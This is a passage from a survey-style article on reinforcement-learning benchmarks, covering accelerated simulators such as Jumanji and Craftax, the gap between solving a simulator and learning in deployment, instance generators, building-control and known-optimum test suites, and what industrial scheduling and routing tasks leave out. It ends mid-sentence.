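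So far, researchers have used much of the extra speed for longer runs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated robot tasks with safety limits that train up to 200 times faster than comparable tasks on CPUs. The researchers train for 500 million steps and use ten seeds, because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. But this happens with almost any average, since the interval's width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of runs. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that ten seeds are enough to tell two similar methods apart.

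### What acceleration requires of a simulator

JAX requires the size of every array to be fixed before it compiles a function. The original Crafter can add creatures as the player moves around, but the JAX version allows at most three zombies, three cows and two skeletons. It runs the calculations for all eight at every step, even when fewer are present. Matthews and colleagues say that the original game rarely had more than this, so little is lost. A simulated warehouse with a queue of orders would need a similar limit, and the days with an unusually long queue may matter most.

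Choices between different calculations also add computation. When thousands of copies run together, the chip cannot follow a different branch of the program for each one, so it calculates every branch for every copy and discards the results it doesn't need. Jumanji's Rubik's Cube has 18 possible turns, and the accelerated simulator calculates all 18 for every cube but keeps only one. An industrial simulator with many special cases, such as start-up, shutdown and emergency modes, would waste a lot of computation this way.

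The same problem affects resets, because some copies finish an episode while others are still running. The simplest solution is to prepare a new starting state for every copy at every step, but almost all of these go unused. For the Rubik's Cube, a reset takes about 100 times as much computation as a step. Matthews and colleagues instead generate one new world for every 16 copies and share these among the copies that need one, which roughly doubled the speed of their larger game, Craftax. In Farr's tests, a similar method made Kinetix, a physics environment with resets that take a lot of computation, 5 to 22 times faster.

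### What Jumanji's speed figures measure

Bonnet and colleagues report two kinds of speed test. The first counts simulation steps per second with 128 to 8,192 copies of each task. It applies the same action 50 times in every copy and then repeats the procedure. It leaves out resets, which they say take a lot of computation in some tasks, and involves no neural network or learning. The test measures how well the simulation itself scales, but it overstates the speed a researcher would get in training, especially for a task like the Rubik's Cube.

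The second test is closer to what researchers need, because it measures how long an agent takes to reach 92 per cent performance on Connector. According to the main text, the time fell from roughly 11.5 hours on 8 TPU cores to 1.5 hours on 128. The appendix gives slightly different values:

| TPU cores | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to 92 per cent | 12.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

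Sixteen times as many cores made training 7.7 times faster by the figures in the text and 9.1 times faster by those in the table, so Bonnet and colleagues are generous in calling the scaling approximately linear. In the table, going from 8 to 16 cores cut the time by a factor of three, although twice the hardware should at most halve it. The next eightfold increase cut it by only another factor of three. The time at which a learning curve first crosses a threshold can vary a lot between runs, so the 8-core figure may come from an unusually slow run.

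Farr's results show a similar loss, with each added GPU shortening the wait for a result by less than the one before. On the rewrite of Crafter, eight GPUs processed steps 3.7 times as fast as one when the total number of copies stayed the same. The agent first reached a moderately good score in 72 seconds instead of 205, which is 2.8 times as fast.

### Solving a simulator and learning in deployment

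In another paper titled *Position*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that researchers use simulators for two different purposes and often fail to say which. Some want to solve the simulator itself. For example, an engineer planning a wastewater plant may want the best controller for the simulated plant to judge the design. Others use a simulator as a stand-in for deployment, where an agent has to learn while it controls a real system. They would prefer to test a new algorithm in a real setting, such as a data centre, but a simulator is cheaper and allows controlled experiments.

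The two purposes allow different things:

| | Solving a simulator | Standing in for learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | as many as the hardware can run | one |
| Resets | the researcher can return the agent to any state | the agent continues from wherever the system is |
| Outcomes | the agent can try several actions from the same state | the agent sees the result of one action |
| Measure of success | the best policy found, and the computation used | the reward collected throughout learning |

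A haulage firm with 50 vans counts as one environment in this sense. Running 128 copies would mean having 128 firms, each with its own vans and customers, and letting one agent learn from all of them.

Vandergrift and colleagues illustrate the difference with PQN, a relative of DQN that can learn from up to 1,024 copies of a game. They ran it with 30 seeds on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, first with 128 copies and then with one. With one copy, it learned much more slowly and, under the default settings, also performed worse. Collecting 4,096 steps before each update, so that every update used as much data as before, restored the performance but not the speed.

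Their comparison counts one step in all 128 copies as a single step, so the parallel agent gets 128 times as much data per step. That would be unfair in a test of how efficiently an algorithm uses data, but this comparison is meant to show the effect of the extra data, because a real system produces only one stream. Vandergrift and colleagues mention physical systems that act only once every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. At that rate, a million steps would take about nine and a half years, and the billion steps of a typical Craftax run would take about 9,500 years.

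One advantage of a slow system is that the computer has five minutes to compute between actions. An algorithm could use this time to go over its past data many times and so learn more from each step. But testing such an algorithm takes a long time even in a fast simulator, because the learning is then the slow part. Researchers who want quick results therefore have a reason to prefer algorithms that do little computation per step and use a lot of data, even though this plant needs the opposite.

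Running parallel copies of a simulation can help even when the total amount of data is limited. One version of the Craftax benchmark allows only a million steps and is meant to test how efficiently algorithms use data. Matthews and colleagues, who created the benchmark, still got better results on this version with many parallel copies. A good score on it therefore doesn't show that the same algorithm would do well with a million steps from a single system.

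### Resets, exploration and tuning

The second experiment shows that researchers who do want to solve a simulator often underuse it. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. In one version, they regularly started an episode at a random point fairly near the goal. They stopped these resets after two million steps and trained for another two million. The agent trained with resets quickly overtook the ordinary one and kept its lead after the resets stopped. PPO users commonly run parallel copies of a simulator but rarely use resets, although both are possible only in simulation.

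The third experiment, by Vandergrift and colleagues, compares two measures of an agent's performance. The online return counts the rewards an agent receives while it learns, including those from bad actions it tries before it knows which are good. Many papers instead report evaluation runs, in which the researcher pauses learning and tests the current policy, usually without exploration. The experiment used SAC on a simulated running robot, with 30 runs, and DQN on a simplified Atari game, with 50 runs. The evaluation runs gave higher and smoother curves in both cases.

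They concede that the gap was not very big, but it would matter more where a single bad action can do lasting damage. In their example, an agent controls the chemical dosing at a water treatment plant, and the plant bears the consequences of every experiment the agent makes. A good evaluation score would show only how the plant would have fared under a policy it never used.

In a longer run with PPO, over 50 million steps and 20 seeds, the agent reached a good level of performance and then got much worse. Somebody who wants to solve the simulator can save the best policy and ignore the later decline, but the same run is a failure for an agent that has to keep learning in a real system.

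Tuning also relies on the simulator. A researcher can try dozens of settings, keep the best and ignore the reward lost in the other trials. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that Rainbow has 25 hyperparameters and its published tuning procedure assumes a fresh simulator for every trial. In deployment, every failed trial would count toward the result. Even an algorithm that learns from a single copy of the simulator and never uses resets can therefore score well because it was tuned in simulation.

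### Objections to the distinction

One of several objections that Vandergrift and colleagues discuss is that the purpose of a simulator is usually clear from context. They answer with the example of Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. Dreamer learns its own model of the game and plans with it. This would be unnecessary if the aim were only to solve Minecraft, because Dreamer could plan with the game itself. But it also learns from 64 copies of the game, which a robot in the real world could not do.

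A second objection is that researchers should use whatever gives the fastest feedback and close the gap to deployment later. Vandergrift and colleagues accept this, provided that papers state which parts of a method depend on the simulator. This answer is reasonable for a single paper but weaker for the field as a whole, because researchers choose which ideas to pursue based on benchmark results. If an idea works well with one copy of the simulation but does worse than methods that use a thousand, it may be abandoned before anyone tries to close the gap.

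Better algorithms may overcome problems such as missing information or slow learning, but no algorithm can create a second copy of a plant. This is how Vandergrift and colleagues answer the objection that everybody already knows reinforcement learning works less well in deployment. They also reject the view that any use of simulator-only features is bad practice. Researchers have used simulators to find new strategies in Go and faster ways to multiply matrices, and nobody needed those agents to learn in the real world.

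A common case between the two is sim-to-real transfer, in which a firm trains a policy in an accurate simulator and then installs it in the real system. The firm can use as many copies and resets as it likes during training. For the delivery round, solving the simulator could even be most of the job, because a firm that knows its orders and distances in the morning can work out the route before the van leaves. Many of Jumanji's routing and packing tasks are like this, so parallel training is less of a weakness there than it would be in a suite about controlling plants. The distinction matters most when no accurate simulator exists, or when the plant changes and the agent has to keep learning.

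### Simulators that are hard to accelerate

Sim-to-real transfer still requires a simulator fast enough to train in, and many industrial simulators are too slow. Vandergrift and colleagues mention Aspen HYSYS and DWSIM, two programs that chemical engineers use to model processes such as carbon capture and water treatment. Such programs typically solve large sets of equations for flows, temperatures and pressures by repeated approximation. The number of repetitions can differ from one state to the next, so thousands of copies running in step would have to wait for the slowest. These programs also contain many special cases, and an outside researcher cannot easily rewrite a large commercial program in JAX.

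Detailed models of factories and warehouses are a poor fit for accelerated simulators, which work best with fixed-size arrays and copies of the simulation that all do the same thing at once. In these models, queues grow and shrink, machines break down, and events happen at irregular times. Developers can write a simplified version that fits, but the benchmark then omits the details they removed.

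Researchers can also leave a slow simulator on the CPU and run it alongside the learning. Farr's software supports this, and he considers the delay from moving data acceptable when each simulation step takes milliseconds. In his tests, simple pole balancing on CPUs ran at about 21,000 steps per second, compared with 3.7 million for a simplified Atari game that ran entirely on a GPU. If a simulator needs a full second per step, software of this kind can do little except run more copies on more computers. With one copy, a million steps would take 11.6 days, and repeating the run with 100 random seeds would take more than three years.

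A task that is too slow to simulate can become fast enough if someone rewrites its simulator. Tomilin and colleagues could build their fast robot tasks because a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator for accelerators already existed. They report that research on safe reinforcement learning still relies mostly on CPU simulations. The accelerated benchmarks in their overview cover textbook control problems, games, grid worlds, combinatorial optimisation, operations research and the physics of moving bodies, but the categories don't include process simulation.

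The demand for speed thus favours problems with compact rules, a fixed size and fast resets. Routing, packing and puzzles meet these conditions well, which may partly explain why they make up Jumanji. A chemical plant meets few of them, even if a better controller would benefit its operator more than a slightly shorter route would benefit a haulage firm.

Results from fast suites may also be a poor guide for firms with slow simulators. When Matthews and colleagues tested five methods in Craftax, PPO with memory was clearly ahead after a billion steps, but the differences between the methods were much smaller with a million. A firm that can run only a million steps would learn little from the billion-step ranking about which method to choose.

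## How a suite can be extended, and what extension cannot add

Fast simulators exist mainly for problems with compact rules, so a firm with a different kind of problem will often have to extend a suite before it can use it. The work this takes depends on what has to change. For the delivery round in Jumanji, it ranges from changing one number to writing a whole program:

| Kind of extension | Example | What the user has to write |
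|---|---|---|
| New instances | customers in clusters instead of scattered at random | an instance generator |
| A harder setting | 200 customers instead of 20 | a different number in the existing generator |
| A new reward or new dynamics | a fixed cost for each return to the depot, or travel times that vary with traffic | a reward function, or new rules for how the state changes |
| A new environment | a cooling plant | everything, including the states and actions |

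### The parts of an environment

Every Jumanji environment must define four functions. The reset function produces a starting state and the first observation, and the step function advances the simulation by one action. The other two specify the shape, data type and limits of the observations and the actions. A training program can read these specifications to run on a new environment, although someone still has to supply a suitable network.

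In most of the environments, the reset function calls a separate instance generator. The step function does not depend on the generator, so a user can replace scattered customers with clustered ones without changing the rules for driving, loading and scoring. Any change in an agent's score then comes from the instances. Adding traffic takes more work than replacing the generator or reward function, because the user has to rewrite the step function and add travel times to the state.

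For a cooling plant, the user writes all four functions, starting from Bonnet and colleagues' template. Their specifications allow continuous actions, such as a valve setting, although none of the built-in tasks uses them. The template does not include the plant's equations, which are usually the hard part. The user can then add the environment to a registry, a list of names and standard settings from which others can load it.

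### Four generators and a chip

Bonnet and colleagues tested whether more varied training instances make an agent more robust. They used the travelling salesman problem, in which the agent looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They trained two agents with the same network and settings for 300 million steps each. One trained only on cities scattered uniformly over a square. The other trained on a mixture from four generators: the uniform one, one that gathers cities into clusters, one that squeezes them towards a line, and one that pushes them away from a point and leaves a hole.

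The test instances came from 102 problems in chip design, where the "cities" are points on a chip. These problems have between 131 and 744,710 points, but the test environment had 50 cities, so the team drew 50 points at random from each problem ten times, giving 1,020 instances. On these unfamiliar layouts, the agent trained on four generators found shorter tours than the other agent, with an average length of 5.815 (± 0.025). On new instances of the familiar uniform layout, there was no significant difference between the two agents.

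The paper's main text gives 50 training cities, but an appendix gives 20. If 20 is correct, both agents also had to plan tours two and a half times as long as any they had trained on, so the result partly reflects the change in tour length.

Bonnet and colleagues call the test instances real-world, but sampling only 50 points from each original problem removes much of its structure. Fifty points are 38 per cent of the smallest problem and about one point in 15,000 of the largest. A random sample roughly preserves which areas are crowded and which are empty, but it loses the rows, regular spacing and tight groups. If the points of the largest problem were spread evenly, thinning them to 50 would make the distance between neighbours about 120 times as large, and good tours consist mostly of short moves between neighbours. The 1,020 instances also share only 102 underlying layouts. This is a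 reasonable test of robustness to unfamiliar patterns of density, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could plan a route over an actual chip.

Problem size alone is a serious obstacle. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), which includes tours of up to 10 million cities, finds that learned solvers generalise poorly to instances that differ greatly in size from those they were trained on.

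The choice of instances can also decide which method performs best. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Per Instance Algorithm Configuration on the TSP* describes earlier work in which leading conventional solvers had complementary strengths on standard collections of instances, including uniform, clustered and chip-design ones. A program that picked a solver for each instance did significantly better than any single solver. A suite whose instances all came from one generator would not have shown these complementary strengths.

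### Turning up the difficulty

The second kind of extension keeps the type of instance and makes it larger or harder. Bonnet and colleagues trained their baseline algorithm, A2C, at several levels of difficulty on three tasks:

| Task | Score | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | share of wires connected | 2 wires on a 10 × 10 grid: 0.983<br>10 wires on a 10 × 10 grid: 0.885<br>12 wires on a 12 × 12 grid: 0.855<br>14 wires on a 14 × 14 grid: 0.785 |
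| Container packing | share of the container filled | 10 items: 0.993<br>20 items: 0.934<br>30 items: 0.870 |
| Rubik's Cube, 3 × 3 × 3 | share of cubes solved | 3 scrambling turns: 0.987<br>5 turns: 0.838<br>7 turns: 0.213<br>9 turns: 0 |
| Rubik's Cube, 4 × 4 × 4 | share of cubes solved | 3 scrambling turns: 0.829<br>5 turns: 0 |

Performance declines gradually in the first two tasks and collapses in the third. The collapse probably occurs because random moves seldom reach the cube's all-or-nothing reward, much as in bsuite's deep sea experiment. The smaller cube has 18 possible turns, so an agent that turns at random has about one chance in 5,800 of immediately reversing three scrambling turns, but only one in 612 million of reversing seven. (The true odds are somewhat better, because scrambling turns can cancel out.) Testing only three turns would have made the problem look nearly solved.

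Some of these settings change more than one thing. In the last two steps of Connector, the grid grows along with the number of wires. In the packing task, the agent can observe every free space in the easier settings, but in the hardest setting it can observe at most 50, while the generator allows for up to 60. Part of the drop from 0.934 to 0.870 may therefore come from missing information.

A difficulty setting is most useful to a firm that knows where its own problem lies on the scale. It cannot make a task more realistic in other respects. For example, a task with 300 boxes in a container still has no fragile boxes.

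### Six thousand buildings

*Building2Building* extends the dynamics with a suite that simulates heating, ventilation and air conditioning in EnergyPlus, a detailed program for modelling the energy use of buildings. Every five simulated minutes, the agent observes the weather, the time, the indoor temperatures and the energy use, then sets quantities such as the flow and temperature of the supplied air. EnergyPlus is unusually fast for a detailed simulator, with a step taking between 0.02 milliseconds for a house and 0.41 milliseconds for a medium-sized office.

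The suite contains 1,000 buildings of each of six types, 6,000 in all. The generator for commercial buildings varies seven properties of their shape and outer shell, such as size, window area, insulation and air leakage, within limits that depend on the local climate. One building in ten is reserved for testing. The benchmark defines four settings:

| Setting | What differs between training and testing | Example |
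|---|---|---|
| Goal adaptation | the reward | a constant 21°C, then 21°C only when people are present |
| Dynamics adaptation | the building, within one type | one house, then another |
| Action-space transfer | what the agent controls | air flow only, then air flow and air temperature |
| Cross-domain generalisation | the type of building, with different observations and actions | a shop, then a warehouse |

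The baseline is a reactive controller, a rule-based system of the kind common in real buildings, which for example increases the flow of cool air when a room gets too warm. The score is the agent's total penalty divided by the controller's, so a value below 1 means that the agent did better. The team trained PPO separately on each of eight test buildings per type. The table shows median scores for the simplest task, holding 21°C with no penalty for energy use, and the number of buildings in which PPO won:

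| Building type | One season | The other season |
|---|---|---|
| House | 0.09 (8 of 8) | 3.23 (0 of 8) |
| Restaurant | 0.26 (6 of 8) | 1.12 (2 of 8) |
| Small office | 0.95 (4 of 8) | 0.47 (8 of 8) |
| Warehouse | 1.03 (3 of 8) | 2.32 (0 of 8) |
| Shop | 2.42 (0 of 8) | 2.62 (0 of 8) |
| Medium office | 2.80 (0 of 8) | 1.65 (3 of 8) |

In houses, PPO's penalty was less than a tenth of the controller's in one season and more than three times the controller's in the other. A paper that tested houses in only one season could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on the season. The comparison is also uneven. The controllers had one group of settings per building type and climate zone. The team had tuned these settings on the test buildings, except for a schedule that follows occupancy. PPO had a separate policy for every building and five million steps to learn it, which is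 about 47 years at five minutes per step.

Changing the reward was harder than it looks from the interface. The team scaled the energy penalty to each type of building and climate so that a given weight would have roughly the same effect everywhere. At high weights, the policy for the small office still learned to switch the system off, while temperatures in the medium office hardly changed. The team chose a lower weight that caused no such failure in the buildings they checked.

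For dynamics adaptation, the team compared three kinds of agent on 100 houses. Specialists, each trained on the same house it was tested in, did best by a wide margin. A general agent trained on many other houses did worst. Giving it a few facts about each house, such as floor area and year of construction, helped, but it still did much worse than the specialists. Both kinds of general agent usually kept temperatures near the target but failed badly in a few houses.

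In a further experiment, a single policy trained on shops, restaurants and both kinds of office handled 20 buildings that were not in its training set, and beat the reactive controller in some of them. *Building2Building* gives no results for training on one type of building and testing on another, or for action-space transfer. Its interface is useful because it makes these tests possible, but until they are run there is no evidence of how well any algorithm would do on them.

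### Systems built around a known solution

The building scores show whether PPO beat a controller, but not how well the best possible policy would have done. For most realistic systems, nobody knows what that policy is. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, avoid this problem by choosing the solution first, then constructing a system for which it is optimal.

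For example, a system's state can be a single number s, its distance from a target. The agent applies a correction a, and the next state is f(s) + a plus random noise, where f describes how the system behaves on its own.

1. *Choose the costs.* Each step costs s² + a², and the discount factor is 0.9.
2. *Choose the answer.* The lowest achievable total cost from state s should be 2s², plus a constant for the noise.
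3. *Find the best action for any f.* The agent should minimise a² + 0.9 × 2 × (f + a)², which gives a = −0.643f and a minimum of 0.643f².
4. *Solve for f.* The chosen answer is correct if 2s² = s² + 0.643f², so f = 1.247s.

Without correction, this system's distance from its target grows by about a quarter at every step. The optimal correction is a = −0.802s, which reduces the expected next state to 0.445s. The noise raises the cost but does not change the optimal action.

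Ibrahim and colleagues prove the general conditions under which this works and generate two families of larger systems, one resembling a robot arm with several joints and the other a vehicle. Users can vary the number of joints, the noise and the strength of the controls while the optimal policy remains known. The researchers tested five standard algorithms. The table shows how far each algorithm's average cost exceeded the optimum, as a multiple of the optimal cost:

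| Algorithm | Arm, random starts | Arm, same start every time | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |

TD3 ranked first on the arm with random starts, but its excess cost was still 59 times the optimal cost. An ordinary ranking would not show this gap, because measuring it requires knowing the optimum. Such ratios can become very large when the optimal cost is small, so they are hard to compare between columns, but no algorithm came close to the optimum in any column.

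Changing only the starting states moved TD3 from first place to last, although the gap between it and the next-lowest algorithms, SAC and A2C, is within the uncertainty. PPO clearly leads with a fixed start, but its lead on the vehicle is harder to interpret because PPO and A2C trained for far more steps there than the other three algorithms.

To have a known optimum, a system has to fit the mathematics. The generated families have quadratic costs, no constraints and noise that is independent from one step to the next. The arm's equations contain terms that resemble gravity and the pull of neighbouring joints, but the researchers chose them to make the prescribed policy optimal, and a real arm need not behave that way. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that strong results on these families do not guarantee robustness elsewhere. The method is good for measuring how far an algorithm falls short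 of the optimum, but much less useful for predicting how it will perform in a factory.

### How many instances cover a family

A generator can produce more instances than anyone could test, so researchers need to know whether a limited selection is enough. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes a method in which a "teacher" program chooses training environments for a "student" agent and measures the student's progress by its scores on a fixed set of evaluation environments. A theorem in the paper states that some finite set of evaluation environments captures the student's general capabilities across the whole range of environments.

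The proof assumes that, for each parameter, such as wind strength, changes smaller than some threshold alter the student's score only slightly. One can then divide each parameter's range into short intervals and test one value from each. With several parameters, one tests every combination of these values, and the errors from the separate parameters add up.

The result is mathematically unsurprising, and the set of environments it guarantees can be enormous, because the numbers of intervals for each parameter multiply. Ten intervals on one parameter require ten environments, but ten intervals on each of six parameters require a million. If the error shrinks in proportion to the width of the intervals, halving the error for six parameters takes 64 (2⁶) times as many environments. For the seven properties of the commercial buildings, 1,000 buildings could cover all 128 combinations of two intervals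 per property, but not all 2,187 combinations of three.

Li and colleagues used 10 to 15 evaluation environments in their experiments. One of their tasks, a two-legged walker on rough ground, has eight parameters, so dividing each parameter's range into just two intervals would have required 256 environments. The teacher still outperformed rival methods with these small sets, but the theorem does not explain why. In a moon-landing task, 30 evaluation environments worked better than 10, but 40 worked slightly worse than 30, probably because the longer list of scores made the teacher's model harder to train.

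The smoothness assumption can also fail. Reducing the van's capacity from 30 units to 29 hardly affects the delivery round, but reducing it from 10 to 9 makes every round with an order of 10 units impossible. If all order sizes are equally likely, that is about 88 per cent of rounds with 20 customers. Li and colleagues had a related problem when their evaluation set included many extreme environments that no student could solve, which made the teacher significantly worse. Some differences also have no intermediate steps, such as the difference between a building where each room has its own unit and one with a central system.

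A suite can estimate an average score without a million environments. The precision of an average over random instances depends on the number of instances and how much scores vary, not directly on the number of parameters. The grid is needed only for a guarantee about every corner of the range. But rare cases can matter a great deal in industry, and random samples easily miss them. If a policy fails in one building design out of 1,000, a test on 100 random buildings will miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time.

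### What a generator cannot draw

Both the theorem and the sampling argument apply only to a family whose parameters someone has already chosen. A million more delivery rounds from the standard generator would include some very awkward ones, but none with a traffic jam or a customer who cancels. The building generator can vary insulation indefinitely without producing a factory cooling plant. Its limits also exclude some ordinary buildings. Because it ties the insulation of commercial buildings to a recent construction standard and allows less air leakage in colder places, a draughty old office in a cold city may fall outside its range.

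Learned generators have the same limitation. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a model that can generate unlimited new travelling-salesman instances by interpolating between existing ones, so that solvers train on a more practical range of layouts. Interpolation fills the gaps between known examples, but it cannot reveal that the firm's real difficulty is a delivery window.

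Generators can therefore add problems within a family, but they do not show which families are missing. Only people can identify those, by comparing the suite with a list of problems from outside it. Jumanji's history suggests that contributors do not necessarily add the problems such a list would put first. An earlier version had 18 tasks. PacMan, two puzzles and a flat version of container packing brought the total to 22, and a foraging task and a search-and-rescue task followed. Bonnet and colleagues had named the life sciences, agriculture and logistics as areas for future growth, and none of the six additions involves controlling an industrial process.

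### A growing suite and a fixed point of reference

Every addition to a suite makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. Suppose an algorithm averages 0.80 over 18 tasks, and the suite gains four tasks on which it scores 0.40. Its average falls to 0.73, although the algorithm hasn't changed. Keeping the suite fixed avoids this problem, but researchers then tune their methods to it for years. *Building2Building* cites this danger as a reason for creating new environments, and MBPO's weakness outside the Gym tasks, which long went unnoticed, is an example.

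Version numbers are the usual compromise. Jumanji's registry adds one to each name, as in "Snake-v1", and the maintainers raise it after a significant change. The container-packing task is at version 2. If a paper gives the version, others can load the same rules and standard settings. But a user who supplies another generator, or another number of cities, is running a different test under the same name. The version number alone would not show whether the travelling-salesman agents trained on 20 cities or 50.

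A generator can ease the conflict within one family of problems. If its rules and settings stay fixed, researchers can draw new test instances every year, which prevents them from tuning to particular instances while the kind of problem stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues instead publish fixed instances, together with the random numbers for the starting states and the noise, so that every algorithm faces the same conditions. A suite can offer both, using the fixed instances for exact comparisons and the new ones to check for overfitting.

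Neither method helps with a new family of tasks, because the older algorithms have no scores on it. Somebody has to run them again with proper tuning and enough seeds, which can take months per algorithm for a task as slow as container packing. Researchers who cannot do this have a good reason to keep publishing results on the old tasks, even after better tasks are available.

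## What is lost when an industrial problem becomes a benchmark task

Anyone who turns an industrial problem into a benchmark task has to leave most of it out. Some omissions don't affect which algorithm does best, but others reverse the ranking, and it is hard to tell which are which from the finished task.

### From the factory and the depot to the benchmark

In the job-shop scheduling problem, each job passes through several machines in a fixed order, and each machine handles one job at a time. The agent decides which job a machine takes next, usually with the goal of finishing the last job as early as possible. Real workshops have this problem along with many others, and so do delivery depots. The standard benchmark versions of both leave out much the same things:

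| Omission | In the factory | At the depot | What the benchmark assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup times | a machine needs cleaning or new tools between jobs | vans need loading, and drivers need time at the door | switching to the next job or customer takes no extra time |
| Breakdowns | a machine stops halfway through a job | a van breaks down or a road closes | everything works all day |
| Late orders | an urgent job arrives during the shift | a customer calls after the vans have left | the agent knows every order at the start |
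| Working hours | shifts end and operators take breaks | drivers have legal limits, and some customers are out in the morning | work can go on without a pause |
| Data errors | the computer lists a busy machine as free | an address or order size is wrong | the observation is correct |
| Several objectives | punctuality, energy use and overtime | punctuality, fuel and a fair division of work | one number, such as finishing time or distance |
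| Human overrides | a foreman moves a job forward | a driver takes another route | everyone follows the plan exactly |

Some researchers have put these features back. Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann (2025), in *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints*, add transport between machines, limited storage space, breakdowns, random durations and setup times that depend on the order of the jobs. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) adds breakdowns to a standard collection of job-shop instances. In one of its schedules, an operation that needs 14 time steps takes 18 because the machine breaks down partway through.

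### How five hours of cleaning change the plan

Even in a workshop with two jobs and two machines, an omission can change the best plan. Job A needs machine 1 for 3 hours and then machine 2 for 2 hours. Job B needs machine 2 for 2 hours and then machine 1 for 4 hours. The only real decision is which job goes first on machine 1.

If A goes first on machine 1, it occupies that machine until hour 3. B has already finished on machine 2 by then, so it uses machine 1 from hour 3 to hour 7. A finishes on machine 2 at hour 5, and the whole schedule takes 7 hours. If B goes first on machine 1, the machine is idle until hour 2 and then works on B until hour 6. A then uses machine 1 until hour 9 and machine 2 until hour 11, when the schedule ends.

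Now suppose machine 1 needs 5 hours of cleaning when B follows A, but none when A follows B. This can happen on a paint line, because the nozzle must be cleaner to spray white after black than black after white.

| Order on machine 1 | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| B first | 11 hours | 11 hours |

An agent trained without the cleaning time would learn to run A first, which is optimal in the benchmark but slower in the workshop. Omitting the cleaning time is not always harmful. If cleaning takes c hours, running A first takes 7 + c hours, so it remains the better plan as long as c is below 4. With one hour of cleaning, the agent would still choose the better plan, although the finishing time in the benchmark would be an hour too short.

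### Routes on real roads

The delivery round also omits roads, which are even more basic than working hours. Jumanji's generators can change where the customers are, but the van still drives in straight lines between them. *RADAR* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned routing solvers mainly assume straight-line distances, which are the same in both directions. Real distances are asymmetric because of one-way streets and turn restrictions.

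Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RRNCO*, used OpenStreetMap data to calculate road distances and driving times in 100 cities. They trained a new model, also called RRNCO, on 80 of the cities and compared it with other learned solvers and with conventional ones. The table shows how much longer each method's routes were than those of the best conventional solver, on new instances from the training cities:

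| Method | One tour through all stops | Limited van capacity | Capacity and time windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools (conventional) | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| RRNCO (learned) | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| MatNet (learned) | 4.0% | 7.3% | not tested |
| POMO (learned) | 34.2% | 23.2% | 12.6% |

The best conventional solver was LKH3 for the single tour and PyVRP for the other two problems. On the limited-capacity test set, PyVRP took seven hours and RRNCO took 26 seconds on a graphics card.

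RRNCO beats OR-Tools on the first two problems, but adding time windows, the periods in which customers accept deliveries, reverses the order on the third. Time windows are one of the omissions listed above. POMO is far behind in all three columns, partly because its input includes only the customers' coordinates and not the road distances. Son and colleagues also did not retrain it on their data, so its result does not show how well it could do on real roads.

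Comparing training data gives more direct evidence that artificial distances hurt performance on real roads. When Son and colleagues trained MatNet on an older generator of artificial asymmetric distances, its tours on real roads were 111 per cent longer than LKH3's. When they trained the same model on real road data, its tours were within 4 per cent of LKH3's. RRNCO's gap fell from 7.7 per cent with randomly perturbed distances to 1.8 per cent with real ones. Asymmetry alone was therefore not enough, and the models apparently also needed to learn the particular patterns that roads produce.

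The RRNCO model also did well in cities outside its training set, where its tours were 2.3 per cent longer than LKH3's. Testing on new cities gives better evidence of generalisation than testing on new instances from the same cities. But the road data come from a map and a routing program rather than from real van journeys, so they leave out many of the delays drivers meet.

Son and colleagues also tested the solvers on a benchmark with random, time-dependent traffic. RRNCO had the lowest cost, 601.0, and another learned solver, RF, reached 602.2. The gap between the two models had been large in the road test with limited capacity, where RF was nearly 24 per cent behind PyVRP. OR-Tools found valid routes for only 24 per cent of the traffic instances within 1,000 seconds. This result is hard to interpret, because a simple method that repeatedly drives to the nearest customer and then improves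 the route found valid solutions for every instance in 10 seconds. OR-Tools may have done badly partly because of how the researchers set it up. The comparison does not include PyVRP.

### When the scheduler's information is out of date

Even with real road distances, a dispatcher can make poor decisions if the screen shows a van in the wrong place. Hoss and Klarmann (2026) study the corresponding problem in factories in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching*. A simulated job shop gives the agent a complete and current state and carries out all its decisions. In a factory, reports from machines and from the order system arrive at different times. A job may look ready when its material is still under a quality hold. An operator may also run a different job from the one the agent chose.

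By "execution semantics" they mean explicit rules for turning a decision into an action: what information the decision uses, which actions are permissible, when a decision becomes final and how to record the outcome. They propose a layer of software between the scheduling policy and the factory that works in four steps:

1. *Freeze the information.* When a machine becomes free, the layer takes a snapshot of the latest available data, so that the state does not change while the policy is deciding.
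2. *List the permissible jobs.* The policy may choose only jobs that appear physically ready and that the order system has also released.
3. *Check for news.* If an important update arrives before the decision takes effect, the layer cancels the decision and starts again.
4. *Record what happened.* The layer stores the policy's choice, the order system's response, the physical result and any human intervention separately.

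The last step makes it possible to tell a bad decision from bad information. The policy made a mistake if the snapshot already showed that a job was blocked, but even a perfect policy could have made the same choice if that information had not yet arrived.

Hoss and Klarmann tested the layer in a simulation with one machine. A job was blocked in the order system with a probability of 14 per cent, by a physical fault with 10 per cent and by a human override with 7 per cent. The time between looking at the data and committing to a job was 0.85 time units. They varied how late updates arrived and measured tardiness, the average lateness of a job weighted by its priority:

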